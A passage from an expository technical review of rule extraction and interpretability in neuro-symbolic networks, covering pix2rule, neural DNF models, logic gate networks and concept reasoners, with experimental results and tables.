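A relation of this kind can express an ordering, such as "the first object scores higher than the second by some margin". The network can then express sameness with two negated atoms, because if neither object scores much higher than the other, their scores are about equal. The extracted rule contains `not binary(Y,Z,9)` and `not binary(Z,Y,9)`, which together have this form. Reading relation 9 as an ordering is a guess, but it suggests that the meaning people were looking for may lie in groups of atoms. Someone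 who inspects relation 6 alone would then see only part of a comparison.

The network had the information it needed to compare shapes and colours, at least for uniformly coloured objects. In the same run, the extra output repainted the pictures from the selected objects with an average error of 0.012 on pentominoes and 0.030 on hexominoes, so the numbers that describe each object must include its shape and colour in some form. The error was higher on stripes, at 0.133.

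### A second predicate

Cingillioglu repeated the inspection on a larger program, from the hidden-layer version trained on all four tasks with 1,000 pictures. The program scored 0.97 on pentominoes and hexominoes and 0.96 on stripes. Its most important atom was `not binary(V,Z,23)`, and deleting it lowered the score by 39 percentage points. Relation 23 is one of the invented predicates, so the program contains a definition of it. Cingillioglu again plotted examples and found it difficult to say what they had in common.

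Here one can get further by reading the program than by looking at the plot. One of its two rules for the label is, without the conditions that the four objects are different,

```
t :- binary(X,Y,23), not binary(V,Z,23).
```

Relation 23 is defined as false of a pair exactly when nine conditions all hold. One is that the picture doesn't come from the "same" task. The other eight involve only seven learned relations, because relation 1 has to be false in both directions, as relation 9 did in the smaller program. The rule therefore requires that one pair of objects meets all nine conditions and the other pair doesn't.

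XOccurs has the same structure, since one pair has to match and the other has to differ. The program also decides XOccurs by this rule alone, because the definitions behind its other rule prevent it from applying to XOccurs pictures. Given the program's high accuracy, it's natural to guess that relation 23 means something like "these two objects differ".

If so, the plot may not have shown it because of the condition about the "same" task. In pictures from that task, relation 23 is true of every pair, including pairs that match. If the plotted examples came from all four tasks, the "true" group could contain both matching and differing pairs. The guess could still be wrong, and checking it would require counting how often relation 23 is false of matching pairs in XOccurs pictures.

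The condition about the "same" task also helps explain the drop of 39 points. Without `not binary(V,Z,23)`, the rule requires only some pair for which relation 23 is true, so it labels every "same" picture true. Deleting this one atom in effect removes nine conditions at once, so the 39-point drop isn't comparable with the 18 points for relation 6.

The definition of an invented predicate is some help here, but much less than the definition of `succ2`, which leads back to the familiar `succ`. Relation 23 traces back to relations 1, 3, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15, each of which is a row of weights.

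### The same rule layer with given predicates

In their graph puzzles, Cingillioglu and Russo used the same kind of rule layer without any images. Each example is a small graph, given as a list of true-or-false facts about its nodes and links, and the label is true if the graph contains one of a few hidden patterns. This is one of the rules the layer learned on the easy version:

```
t :- unary(X,0), not binary(Y,X,0), binary(Y,X,1).
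```

It means some node has property 0, and another node has a link of type 1 to it but no link of type 0. These predicates are numbered too, but anyone can look up what link type 1 is in the data and draw the pattern, so the numbering isn't what makes relation 6 obscure.

Thresholding worked well on these puzzles. The three weights behind this rule were 2.16, −2.27 and 2.23, and the rest were close to zero, so it was easy to choose which to keep. Small weights can't always be dropped, though, because another rule in the same run needed an atom with a weight of only −0.67. Clingo scored 1.00 on the test graphs with the extracted rules. On the hard version, the median score after thresholding was 0.99.

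The thresholded rules could also be accurate despite errors in the training data. When Cingillioglu and Russo flipped 15% of the facts in the training graphs, the best thresholded runs had a median accuracy of at least 0.99 at every difficulty. With 30% flipped, the median stayed at 0.99 on the medium puzzles but fell to 0.74 on the hard ones. Thresholding often improved accuracy in these tests, probably because it used a small set of error-free examples to remove wrong atoms.

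Two established programs for learning logical rules, ILASP and FastLAS, also solved the easy puzzles. FastLAS took about 30 seconds, the neural layer about two minutes, and ILASP 56 minutes. But on a medium puzzle, FastLAS had not finished after 16 hours, while the neural layer still took little more than two minutes.

The graph puzzles differ from the pictures in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. It does show that when the predicates are fixed, the rule layer can learn long rules that survive thresholding and that people can interpret. With pictures, Cingillioglu points out, the network can correct a mistake by changing either the rule or what a predicate means.

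### Should anyone have expected readable predicates?

Cingillioglu thinks the learned predicates probably don't match human concepts. Training rewards only correct labels, so any set of predicates that produces them is equally good, and a match with a human concept would be a coincidence. On their poster, Cingillioglu and Russo warn that the model may even ignore the intended division of labour and learn a rule with only one relation.

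Results from PrediNet suggest that the labels matter a good deal. Shanahan and colleagues wrote out the relations of a small PrediNet trained on "between" as 64 statements in the logic programming language Prolog. They could query them, for example to find which relations have a small value for a given pair, but they say they "lack any intuitive understanding" of the relations. The situation was the same with relation 6, two years earlier.

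They had more success with a task that had four labels, one for each combination of same or different shape and same or different colour. They ran 10,000 pictures through the trained network and plotted the output of each head along the two directions in which it varied most. In some heads, differences in colour lay along one axis and differences in shape along the other. A network has to distinguish shape from colour to get these labels right, whereas for "between" it only has to distinguish a full match from everything else. PrediNet also keeps the size of each difference, so a value near zero can stand for "same". A single relation in pix2rule is either true or false, so it cannot express the size of a difference.

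Learned relations may be useful beyond the task they came from, even if nobody can name them. Shanahan and colleagues trained PrediNet on "between", froze everything except the final layers, and retrained those on three patterns of objects in a column. It reached 90% on striped squares. When they moved from five column patterns to the corresponding row patterns, PrediNet reached 85%, while the four networks they compared it with stayed at chance. *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations* (2022) later used the same method on PrediNet and on a variant with a pre-trained image encoder. Success on a new task is evidence that the frozen relations capture something general about how objects compare, but it doesn't show which relation captures what.

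## Do the extracted rules say what the network computes?

On XOccurs, one of the picture puzzles, pix2rule's median accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.51 when Cingillioglu and Russo thresholded the weights. The rules from such a run explain little about how the network reached 0.96. Later papers by Russo's group at Imperial College London traced much of this loss to one step of the extraction and found a way to reduce it, though they worked mostly on data without images.

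### From trained weights to rules

Extraction starts with a trained neural DNF model, whose weights can be fractional. In 2023, Baugh and colleagues described a four-step version of this process.

The first step, pruning, sets weights to zero where this hardly lowers the model's score (by at most 0.005 in the experiments). It starts with the OR layer, then moves to the AND layer, and also removes any AND unit that has lost all its inputs. Fine-tuning then retrains the remaining weights on the training data so that they can compensate for the missing ones.

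Thresholding sets each remaining weight to 0 if its magnitude is below a cut-off, and otherwise to 6 or −6, keeping its sign. The procedure tries many cut-offs and keeps the one that scores best on examples held back from training. Usually the same cut-off applies to every unit in both layers.

The last step is to write out the rules, with the sign of each remaining weight showing whether its atom is negated. This step loses nothing, as Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, prove. If the inputs are exactly −1 or 1 and *k* literals fail, an AND unit with these weights computes

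6(1 − 2*k*)

before tanh. The result is 6 when every literal holds and −6 or lower when any literal fails, so the unit is true exactly when the rule is. The proof also works in the other direction, which means that a person can write a rule and convert it into weights. If the rules and the trained network disagree, the cause must lie in one of the first three steps.

### Bird species and incident reports

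Baugh and colleagues tested the four steps on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used attributes that crowd workers had recorded for each photograph, such as the colour of the crown, as inputs instead of the photographs themselves. Because the workers often disagreed, Baugh and colleagues gave every bird of a species, including those in the test set, the same list of attributes, based on the most common answers for that species.

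With 200 species there are therefore at most 200 different inputs, and the network sees all of them in training. A perfect test score shows only that it has memorised the output for each input. But this also makes the extraction easier to judge, because if the rules do worse than the network, unfamiliar inputs can't be the cause.

These are the rules from a network trained on three species of albatross:

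```
black_footed_albatross :- not has_bill_colour_black,
                          not has_wing_pattern_solid.
laysan_albatross :- has_crown_colour_white.
sooty_albatross :- not has_bill_colour_buff,
                   has_crown_colour_black,
                   not has_crown_colour_white.
```

The rules would classify a bird with a white crown, a yellow bill and striped wings as both a Laysan and a black-footed albatross. None of the three species has this combination in the data, so the rules always give exactly one species there.

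To get a single species from the rules, Baugh and colleagues trained the network with the fixed "exactly one class" layer described earlier, a model they call neural DNF-EO. They measured results with the Jaccard index, which here is 1 divided by the number of species that come out true, or 0 if the right species isn't among them. Without the layer and with the usual training loss, the right species always had the highest score, but the index was 0.333 for 3 species, 0.100 for 10 and 0.005 for 200, as it would be if every species came out true for every bird. With the layer, the index was 1.000 in all cases before extraction.

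| Species | Trained | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Thresholded | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Nearly all of the loss occurs at thresholding. Baugh and colleagues think this is because it is difficult to keep exactly one class true as the number of classes grows. They used a single random seed for these experiments, so the exact values could shift in a repeat.

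The thresholded units may be individually quite accurate even when the program as a whole is useless for naming a bird. Suppose that after thresholding the right species is always true, but each wrong species is also true for 1% of birds, independently of the others. The average index would then be 0.91 with 20 species and 0.43 with 200. An error rate of about 2% would lower the 200-species average to 0.225.

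Baugh and colleagues also generated noise-free data from rules they had made up. With 25 classes, of which exactly one could hold, the index fell from 0.995 after training to 0.226 for the extracted rules. With 25 labels that could hold in any combination, macro F1 fell only from 1.000 to 0.987. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, and macro F1 averages this over the labels. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the first fell far more than the second.

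The other real data set, TMC2007-500, contains incident reports. The inputs record which words occur in a report, and the labels are up to 22 types of anomaly, several of which can apply at once. The rules scored about as well as the network. With three labels, the macro F1 was 0.745 for the trained network and 0.754 for the rules, and with all 22 labels it was 0.094 for both. But 0.094 is far below the 0.545 that an ordinary network of the same size reached, and the neural DNF model itself had scored about 0.45 earlier in training, before δ rose past 0.5 and the units had to behave more like logic.

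Equal scores are also weak evidence of faithfulness when the network is usually wrong, because the rules can have the same score and be wrong about different reports. With the birds, the network never makes a mistake, so every mistake in the rules is a disagreement with the network. Baugh and colleagues compared scores at each stage instead of counting how often the rules and the network agreed, so the result for 22 labels is weak evidence of whether the rules are faithful.

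### A unit that no single rule matches

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, looked for the loss inside individual units. Their example is an AND unit with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 on the atoms *a*₁ to *a*₅. Before tanh, its value is 6 minus twice the total weight of the literals that fail. If `not a1` or `not a5` fails, the value is therefore at most 6 − 12 = −6, and the unit is false. If both hold, the output depends on the three small weights:

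| How many of `not a2`, `not a3` and `a4` hold | Value before tanh | Output |
|---|---|---|
| three | 6 | true |
| two | 2 | true |
| one | −2 | false |
| none | −6 | false |

The unit requires `not a1`, `not a5` and at least two of the other three literals. It is true for four of the 32 possible inputs.

Thresholding can't reproduce this. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five literals, and the resulting rule is true for only one input. A cut-off between 2 and 6 keeps just `not a1` and `not a5`, which makes the rule true for eight. No other single conjunction would work either, since a conjunction can't express "at least two of three." But three rules together match the unit exactly:

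```
c :- not a1, not a5, not a3, a4.
c :- not a1, not a5, not a2, a4.
c :- not a1, not a5, not a2, not a3.
```

As noted earlier, an AND unit stays true as long as its failing literals together weigh less than half the largest weight. A rule can therefore omit any set of literals whose total weight is below that threshold. Here the largest weight is 6, so the threshold is 3. A rule can omit one literal of weight 2, but not two, because together they weigh 4, and it can never omit a literal of weight 6. Omitting each of the three small literals in turn gives these three rules. A fourth rule with all five literals would add nothing, because any input that satisfies it also satisfies the other three.

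Baugh and colleagues call such a unit entangled. They say entangled units often occur even when training includes the penalty |*w*| · |6 − |*w*||, which is zero only for weights of −6, 0 and 6.

One could also rule out entangled units by design. The appendix to *Neural DNF-MT* derives a stricter bias that uses the smallest nonzero weight in place of the largest:

*b* = min|*w*ᵢ| − Σ|*w*ᵢ|

In the example, the value before tanh becomes 2 minus twice the total weight of the failing literals. Even one failing literal brings it to −2 or lower, so the unit is a true AND whatever its weights are. But networks with this bias were harder to train, and the paper keeps the original version. The original unit's looser AND spoils the extraction, but it may be part of what makes the network trainable.

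### Splitting one unit into several rules

The disentanglement method applies the half-weight condition to every AND unit. It lists the literals whose weight is less than half the largest and searches for sets of them whose combined weight is also below half the largest. For each set that cannot be enlarged, it creates a new unit without those literals and gives the remaining literals weights of −6 or 6. It connects the new units to the OR layer in place of the old one. Finally, it thresholds the OR layer as before, or leaves it unchanged in models that output probabilities.

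If the OR layer negates the AND unit, the method creates a unit for each way the AND can fail. The example has five such ways: *a*₁ is true, *a*₅ is true, or one of the three pairs of small literals fails.

Baugh and colleagues prove that the new units together agree with the old one on every input whose values are all exactly −1 or 1. They tested the method on ten data sets, averaging over at least five runs for each. The last four data sets in the table are models of gene networks, where the task is to predict which genes will be active at the next time step. The last two columns compare the number of extracted rules with the number of branches in a decision tree, which classifies an example by a series of yes-or-no questions.

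| Data set | F1 lost with thresholding | F1 lost with splitting | Rules | Tree branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (artificial puzzles) | 0.076 | 0.008 | 4.0 | 49.0 |
| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 | 5.0 | 18.2 |
| Mushroom | 0.316 | 0.029 | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 | 27.6 | 31,394 |
| Car | 0.122 | 0.027 | 25.7 | 109.2 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.036 | 0.043 | 38.9 | 868.4 |
| Flower development | 0.085 | 0.007 | 26.7 | 581.8 |
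| Budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 | 48.4 | 1,521.3 |
| Fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 | 21.8 | 392.5 |
| Mammalian cell cycle | 0.045 | 0.005 | 21.5 | 424.2 |

Splitting reduces the loss on nine of the ten data sets, in several cases by more than 90%. On Covertype the loss is slightly larger, but the difference of 0.007 is not much more than the standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004. (The scores in another table of the paper imply a loss of 0.036 for the extracted Covertype rules, the same as with thresholding.)

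The comparison with decision trees somewhat overstates how compact the rules are. A tree also needs branches for cases where the conclusion is false, while a rule program has no rules for them. For Car and Covertype, the rule count covers only the AND layer, although the classification also depends on an OR layer that outputs probabilities. The larger trees were also sometimes more accurate. On Covertype, the tree had an F1 of 0.914, compared with 0.823 for the extracted rules. Baugh and colleagues also tried a method that searches for small, accurate trees. On Mushroom, its trees averaged 3.4 branches, about as compact as the rules, but their F1 was 0.893, compared with 0.971 for the rules.

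One program for budding yeast contains these three rules:

```
l2 :- a2, not a8.
l2 :- a1, not a8.
l2 :- a1, a2.
```

These rules amount to "at least two of `a1`, `a2` and `not a8`." This condition needs only three rules, but the number grows quickly. Suppose an AND unit has a weight of 21 on one literal and a weight of 1 on each of twenty others. Up to ten of the twenty may fail, because their combined weight is still below half the largest weight, 10.5. Writing this unit out exactly takes 184,756 rules, one for each choice of ten literals from the twenty.

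The running time of the splitting method also grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses, while thresholding stays fast. Baugh and colleagues capped the time at 180 seconds in their measurements. Pruning shortens the running time considerably because it reduces the number of inputs before the search begins.

### Values between true and false

Splitting works for AND units whose inputs are exactly −1 or 1. The OR layer takes the AND units' outputs as its inputs. These are usually between −1 and 1, and the OR layer can use the intermediate values.

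Baugh and colleagues give an example in which an OR unit has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two AND units. For one input, the first AND unit outputs −0.52 (weakly false) and the second outputs 0.54 (weakly true). The OR unit outputs 0.17, which counts as true. Rounding the AND outputs to −1 and 1 preserves their truth values but changes the OR unit's output to −0.70, which counts as false. The original result depended on how weakly false the first AND unit was, and that information is lost when every unit must be either true or false.

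Splitting this OR unit like an AND unit would produce rules that preserve the wrong answer. Thresholding happens to correct the answer, because with both weights at 6 the OR unit computes −6 + 6 + 6 = 6. This fits their experiments, in which splitting the OR units worked worse than thresholding them. But thresholding can break an OR unit that worked before, as it did in an experiment with *Neural DNF-MT*.

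### Policies that people can edit

*Neural DNF-MT* is about policies, which tell an agent what to do in each situation. Each action is a conclusion of the rule layer. The model converts the OR layer's scores into probabilities with a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If the best policy always takes a definite action, a person can extract ordinary rules. Otherwise the result is a program in ProbLog, a logic programming language with probabilities.

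Pruning here must preserve behaviour more closely than in the bird experiments. It removes a weight only if the agent still takes the same path or, for probabilistic policies, if no action's probability changes by more than 0.001 in any situation. Thresholding must pass the same kind of check where possible.

For a corridor in which the controls are reversed at position 1, one extracted policy was

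```
action(left)  :- in_s_1.
action(right) :- not in_s_1.
```

In this corridor and two longer ones, the extracted rules scored exactly as well as the networks.

Door Corridor was a harder test, in which the agent has to open three doors and walk to a goal. The agent sees a three-by-three grid of cells, each with a code for its contents, such as a wall or a closed door. A small convolutional encoder turns the grid into 16 invented predicates, which the rule layer takes as input. Six of the 32 training runs never produced an agent that finished in time. In 25 of the other 26, an agent following the extracted rules reached the goal in the minimum number of steps.

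Baugh and colleagues then changed the task so that the agent had to stand in front of the goal and operate it like a door. They edited the extracted rules by hand and converted them back into weights of −6, 0 and 6. In the edited program, for example, the agent operates whatever is in front of it when `a_1` and `a_12` are true and `a_3` is false. The agent solved the new task in the minimum number of steps without retraining, whereas an ordinary network trained on the old task failed. A second variant, in which the agent had to operate the goal while standing on it, gave the same results. These edits show that the rules and the encoder are enough to control the agent. They are less direct evidence about the original network, because the edited network was built from the rules.

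The one run that yielded no usable rules failed at thresholding. Its OR unit for action 3 had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three conjunctions. In one situation only the conjunction with weight 0.76 was true, which wasn't enough to trigger the action. Thresholding raised all three weights to 6, so any one conjunction could now trigger the action, and the program chose two actions at once.

Baugh and colleagues work through this example with a cut-off of 0, which keeps every connection. They conclude that thresholding doesn't work for weights whose effects depend on one another, and they leave a better method to future work.

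The results for the card game Blackjack show that an extracted program can score about as well as its network and still play differently. When the agents chose moves according to their probabilities, the networks won 42.2% of games and the programs 40.8%. Baugh and colleagues also found that the preferred move differed from a reference strategy in 20.0% of game situations for the networks and 27.9% for the programs. On average, a program must therefore prefer a different move from its own network in at least 7% of situations. One of these programs contained 201 probabilistic rules and 37 rules for conjunctions, so it would be hard to spot the changed moves by reading it.

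### When the atoms come from another network

In most of these experiments, the atoms were already true or false when they reached the rule layer. An image encoder instead outputs values between −1 and 1, which must be rounded to true or false before the rules apply. Neither the proof in *Neural DNF-MT* nor the proof for splitting covers this rounding.

Rounding can change the conclusion of the unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and bias −12. If every literal holds with a strength of 0.6, the unit's output is 18 × 0.6 − 12 = −1.2, which is false. After rounding, every literal is fully true, so all three extracted rules apply and the conclusion is true. The network and the rules agree on this input only if the average strength of the literals, weighted by the absolute values of their weights, is more than two thirds. For an AND of twenty equally weighted literals, the average strength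 would have to be above 0.95.

Covertype was the only one of the ten data sets on which an ordinary neural network invented the predicates, and the only one on which splitting did no better than thresholding. Baugh and colleagues suggest that the missing guarantee may be one reason and the difficulty of the task another, but we can't determine which from a single data set.

Door Corridor is more encouraging, because its predicates were also learned and the extracted rules still worked in 25 of 26 runs. But its encoder received nine cells with clean codes for walls and doors, a far easier input than pixels. In the pix2rule experiments, which started from pixels, extraction lost anywhere from almost no performance to all performance above chance. Those experiments used thresholding and predate the splitting method, so they don't show how much of the loss came from entangled units and how much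 from predicates that were only weakly true or false.

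## What does greater expressive power cost in readability?

A rule can match its network exactly and still be hard to read, partly depending on what the network can express. Designers can extend a plain DNF by allowing more and longer rules, adding variables and relations, stacking layers so that rules can use invented predicates, or letting each predicate be a more complicated function of its inputs. An extension can shorten a program as well as complicate it, so we have to look at what each one requires the reader to do.

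### One function written four ways

Suppose a label is true when an odd number of ten inputs are true. This function, parity, is about the worst case for a flat DNF. If a conjunction leaves out one of the inputs, flipping that input changes the label but not the conjunction's value. Every conjunction must therefore mention all ten inputs, so it covers just one combination. Half of the 1,024 combinations have an odd number of true inputs, so the DNF needs 512 conjunctions of ten literals. A reader can check a single conjunction by counting its non-negated literals, but would have to read a lot of them to notice what all 512 have in common, or that one is missing.

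Invented predicates shorten the program. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, takes two rules:

```
p2 :- x1, not x2.
p2 :- x2, not x1.
p3 :- p2, not x3.
p3 :- x3, not p2.
```

Continuing up to `p10` takes nine such pairs, or 18 rules with two literals each. `p10` is the label, and the other eight predicates are new symbols that the reader has to understand. They are easy to understand here because `p3` is true when an odd number of the first three inputs are true, and the rest follow the same pattern. If a network combined the inputs in a haphazard order, the program would be just as short, but the reader would need longer to find the pattern.

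With variables, two rules are enough:

```
odd(N) :- succ(M,N), on(N), not odd(M).
odd(N) :- succ(M,N), not on(N), odd(M).
```

`on(N)` means that input *N* is true, and `odd(N)` means that an odd number of the first *N* inputs are true. No rule makes `odd(0)` true, so it is false. The label is `odd(10)`. The same two rules work for a thousand inputs, but the reader has to follow a definition that refers to itself.

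The last option is to put a small neural network inside a predicate. Ten hidden units are enough to compute whether an odd number of ten inputs are true. Unit *i* switches on when at least *i* inputs are true, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. A person can explain this network in one sentence when the weights are chosen by hand. But nothing in training favors such simple weights, and without them the reader has only the numerical values of the weights to go on.

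| Form | Rules | Literals | New predicates | What defines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat DNF | 512 | 5,120 | 0 | – |
| Layers of exclusive ors | 18 | 36 | 8 | two short rules each |
| Rules with variables | 2 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Network inside a predicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 121 weights and constants |

If length were the measure of readability, the last program would win, since it consists of one rule with one atom.

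Cropper and Dumančić compare predicate invention to programmers writing helper functions, which avoid repetition and make code easier to read. Predicate invention also helps the learner by making programs smaller. According to *Turning 30* (2020), smaller programs need fewer training examples and predict more accurately. But a learner gets these benefits whether or not anyone understands the new predicates. The hidden-layer version of pix2rule invents predicates in the same way, and defines them using learned relations whose own definitions are rows of weights.

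### Variables, and what "not" applies to

To express "two of these twenty objects match" without variables, a program needs a conjunction for each of the 190 pairs. With variables it needs one rule. In return, the reader has to keep track of what each letter stands for, which is harder when the rule contains a negation. Suppose a block is clear if no other block is on top of it. This rule looks right but isn't:

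```
clear(X) :- block(X), block(Y), not on(Y,X).
```

It requires only that some block is not on `X`. Since no block is on top of itself, every block passes. The correct version needs a helper predicate:

```
covered(X) :- on(Y,X).
clear(X)   :- block(X), not covered(X).
```

Statements about all objects, or about none, therefore tend to need both variables and layers.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, built a network that can form long chains of this kind. Each layer holds predicates about single objects, pairs and sometimes triples, with truth values between 0 and 1. The layer turns a predicate about pairs into one about single objects by taking the maximum over the second object, which means "for some", or the minimum, which means "for all". A small neural network then computes each new predicate from the available ones. One layer might compute `clear`, and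 a later one might use it to compute `moveable`, which means clear and not the ground. The same weights apply to every object, so the network can handle more objects than were in its training examples.

After training on families of 20 people, it identified relations such as uncle and grandparent in families of 100 without error. After training on examples with at most 12 blocks, it also rearranged 50 blocks into a target pattern in every test.

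Dong and colleagues say in their abstract that the network can "recover lifted rules", meaning rules with variables. Their evidence is that its behaviour carries over to larger problems. In the conclusion, they say the rules are implicit in the weights and leave extracting a human-readable version to future work. They could still recognise some of the learned sorting procedures as selection sort or bubble sort from the network's behaviour.

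The paper "Neural Logic Machines" also tests the system of Evans and Grefenstette, which learns rules people can read, on the five family tasks and five graph tasks. It scored 100% on nine of the ten, the same as Neural Logic Machines. It couldn't do the tenth, finding nodes with exactly two outgoing links, because that requires a predicate with three arguments and the system allows only two. It also couldn't handle the block problems. The system with readable rules was therefore just as accurate on the tasks both systems could run, but it could learn rules for a narrower range of tasks.

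A more powerful predicate can make the rule that uses it easier to read. No single relation in pix2rule can mean "same colour", but one atom could express this if each relation had a hidden layer. The rule would then have fewer atoms, but it would be harder to work out from the weights what that atom detects.

### Networks made only of logic gates

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced a network that has no weights once it is trained. Each unit is a two-input logic gate, such as AND, OR or exclusive or. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four input combinations can be assigned true or false. During training, a unit outputs an average of all 16 gates, weighted by learned probabilities. Afterwards it keeps only the most probable gate. The finished network is itself a logical formula, so no formula has to be extracted from it.

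Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, applied this idea to tabular data. Their networks also learn which units to connect, and convert numbers into true-or-false values by comparing them with learned thresholds. The last layer counts how many of each class's conditions hold, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

Single gates are easy to understand, but combinations of them quickly stop being so. Take four conditions and the formula "(*a* implies *b*) exclusive-or (*c* or *d*)", which uses only three gates. Most people would have to work through the cases before they could say when it is true. Written as a DNF, it becomes

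```
t :- not a, not c, not d.
t :- b, not c, not d.
t :- a, not b, c.
t :- a, not b, d.
```

This is longer and probably easier to use. The count at the end is another difficulty, because one true condition doesn't settle the class. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) describes a version for predicting numbers, in which each condition also has its own weight. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to ordinary rules by using only AND, OR and NOT in an if-then structure.

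Yue and Jha call their networks interpretable by nature and support this with drawings of three of them, including one that predicts heart failure from six features. They didn't test whether people could follow the drawings. The networks vary in size from an average of 39 operations per prediction on liver disease data to 422 on satellite data.

The numbers are far higher for photographs. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) arranges gates into small trees and applies each tree at every position in the picture, as a convolutional layer applies its filters. The paper tests these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks.

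| Network | Gates | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network from 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, S | 0.40 million | 60.38% |
| Convolutional, M | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| Convolutional, B | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| Convolutional, L | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| Convolutional, G | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

Petersen and colleagues measured these accuracies after fixing the gates, so they are the accuracies of exact logic. Every gate is also fully defined in known terms, because the inputs are thresholds on colour values or, in the three larger networks, on the output of fixed detectors for edges and curves. In pix2rule, by contrast, the rule is short but nobody knows what relation 6 means. Reading 61 million gates at one per second would take almost two years. Many of the gates belong to copies of the same tree at different positions, but the logic is still 23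 layers deep. A definition in known terms is therefore not enough for understanding if it is too long to follow.

Petersen and colleagues wanted speed rather than readability. Their 16-million-gate network classifies a picture in 24 billionths of a second on a programmable chip.

Later work has also focused on efficiency. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes networks that learn their connections and reach about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 gates, slightly higher than the 2022 design reached with 48,000. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that widening a network mostly produces similar trees. They added a router, also made of gates, that chooses a group of gates for each picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, accuracy rose from 10.55% to 13.35%. They acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate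 than ordinary image networks. The router also makes the network harder to read, because the reader must first find out which gates apply to the picture.

### A different rule for each input

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, took this idea much further with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which writes a new rule for every input. It starts from concepts with names, such as soft, round and yellow. For each concept it has a truth value and an embedding, a list of numbers that can carry more information than "true" or "false". One neural network reads the embedding and decides whether the concept matters for a class. Another decides whether to negate it. For a particular banana, the result might be

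```
banana :- not round, yellow.
```

The system then applies this rule to the truth values, not the embeddings, to get the label. A person can quickly read the exact rule that produced the label.

But that rule applies to only one banana. The next yellow object could get the rule `banana :- not yellow` and be labelled false. A reader could see that the two rules differ but not why, because a neural network determines internally whether to negate `yellow`. In principle, the network could set every label this way. For parity, it could output `odd :- x1` or `odd :- not x1`, whichever gives the correct answer for the current input, so each rule would be short and exact but explain nothing about parity.

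Barbiero and colleagues summarize a class by joining the rules from all the training examples with OR. In the parity case, this would produce "`x1` or `not x1`", which is always true and so doesn't describe the model. If the system used all ten inputs in each rule, the summary would be the flat DNF with 512 conjunctions.

The design allows these failures, but they may not be common. Barbiero and colleagues made the concepts compete for a place in the rule, which favours short rules. They report that the system recovered the known rules on test problems, even without labels for the concepts. The later Concept-based Memory Reasoner selects only from a fixed list of learned rules, so a person can at least read all of them in advance.

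### Tests with human readers

So far, "readable" has meant that the program looks readable to the person who wrote the paper. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, proposed measuring it in the way schools test reading comprehension. Participants study a program briefly and then answer questions about what follows from it. The average share of correct answers is the program's comprehensibility for that group of people. One of their illustrations is equivalent to this program:

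```
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p(A,C)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
```

Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, is `p(john,harry)` true? It is, since `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent".

Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public for a group if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. `father` is public and `p1` is private, but `p1` is defined directly in terms of public predicates. Relation 6 in pix2rule is also private, and no chain of rules connects it to a public predicate.

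Their first experiment compared programs with and without invented predicates. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous predicate symbols. Inventing a predicate changes both, because it shortens the program but adds an anonymous symbol. Giving `p1` a good name would remove the anonymous symbol and keep the program just as short.

The second experiment used a demanding criterion that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A learning system meets it if people who study the learned program perform better than people who study only the training data. Participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly when given the definition that the program Metagol had learned. So a learned rule can teach people something they wouldn't have found themselves, at least when its conditions can be traced back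 to things they know.

Muggleton and colleagues also review earlier studies suggesting that layout matters as well as length. When Huysmans and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems with several representations of a classifier, people were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), participants rated decision trees as more understandable than rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared decision sets, in which each rule stands alone, with decision lists, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. People who had to describe a class in words were three times as accurate with decision sets, and they wrote shorter descriptions in less time.

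The result for decision lists suggests that layered programs may also be hard to read, because in both a reader has to remember other rules to interpret the current one. But these studies compare ways of presenting conditions. They don't measure how well people can work out the meaning of a condition that only a network defines.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Yue and Jha provide the broadest comparison on identical tasks, testing eight methods on 20 data sets. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The logic network scored higher than an ordinary neural network on 13 data sets, lower on six and the same on one. It beat a decision tree on all 20. The table shows results for five of the data sets and gives the average number of operations per prediction in brackets for the tree and the logic network.

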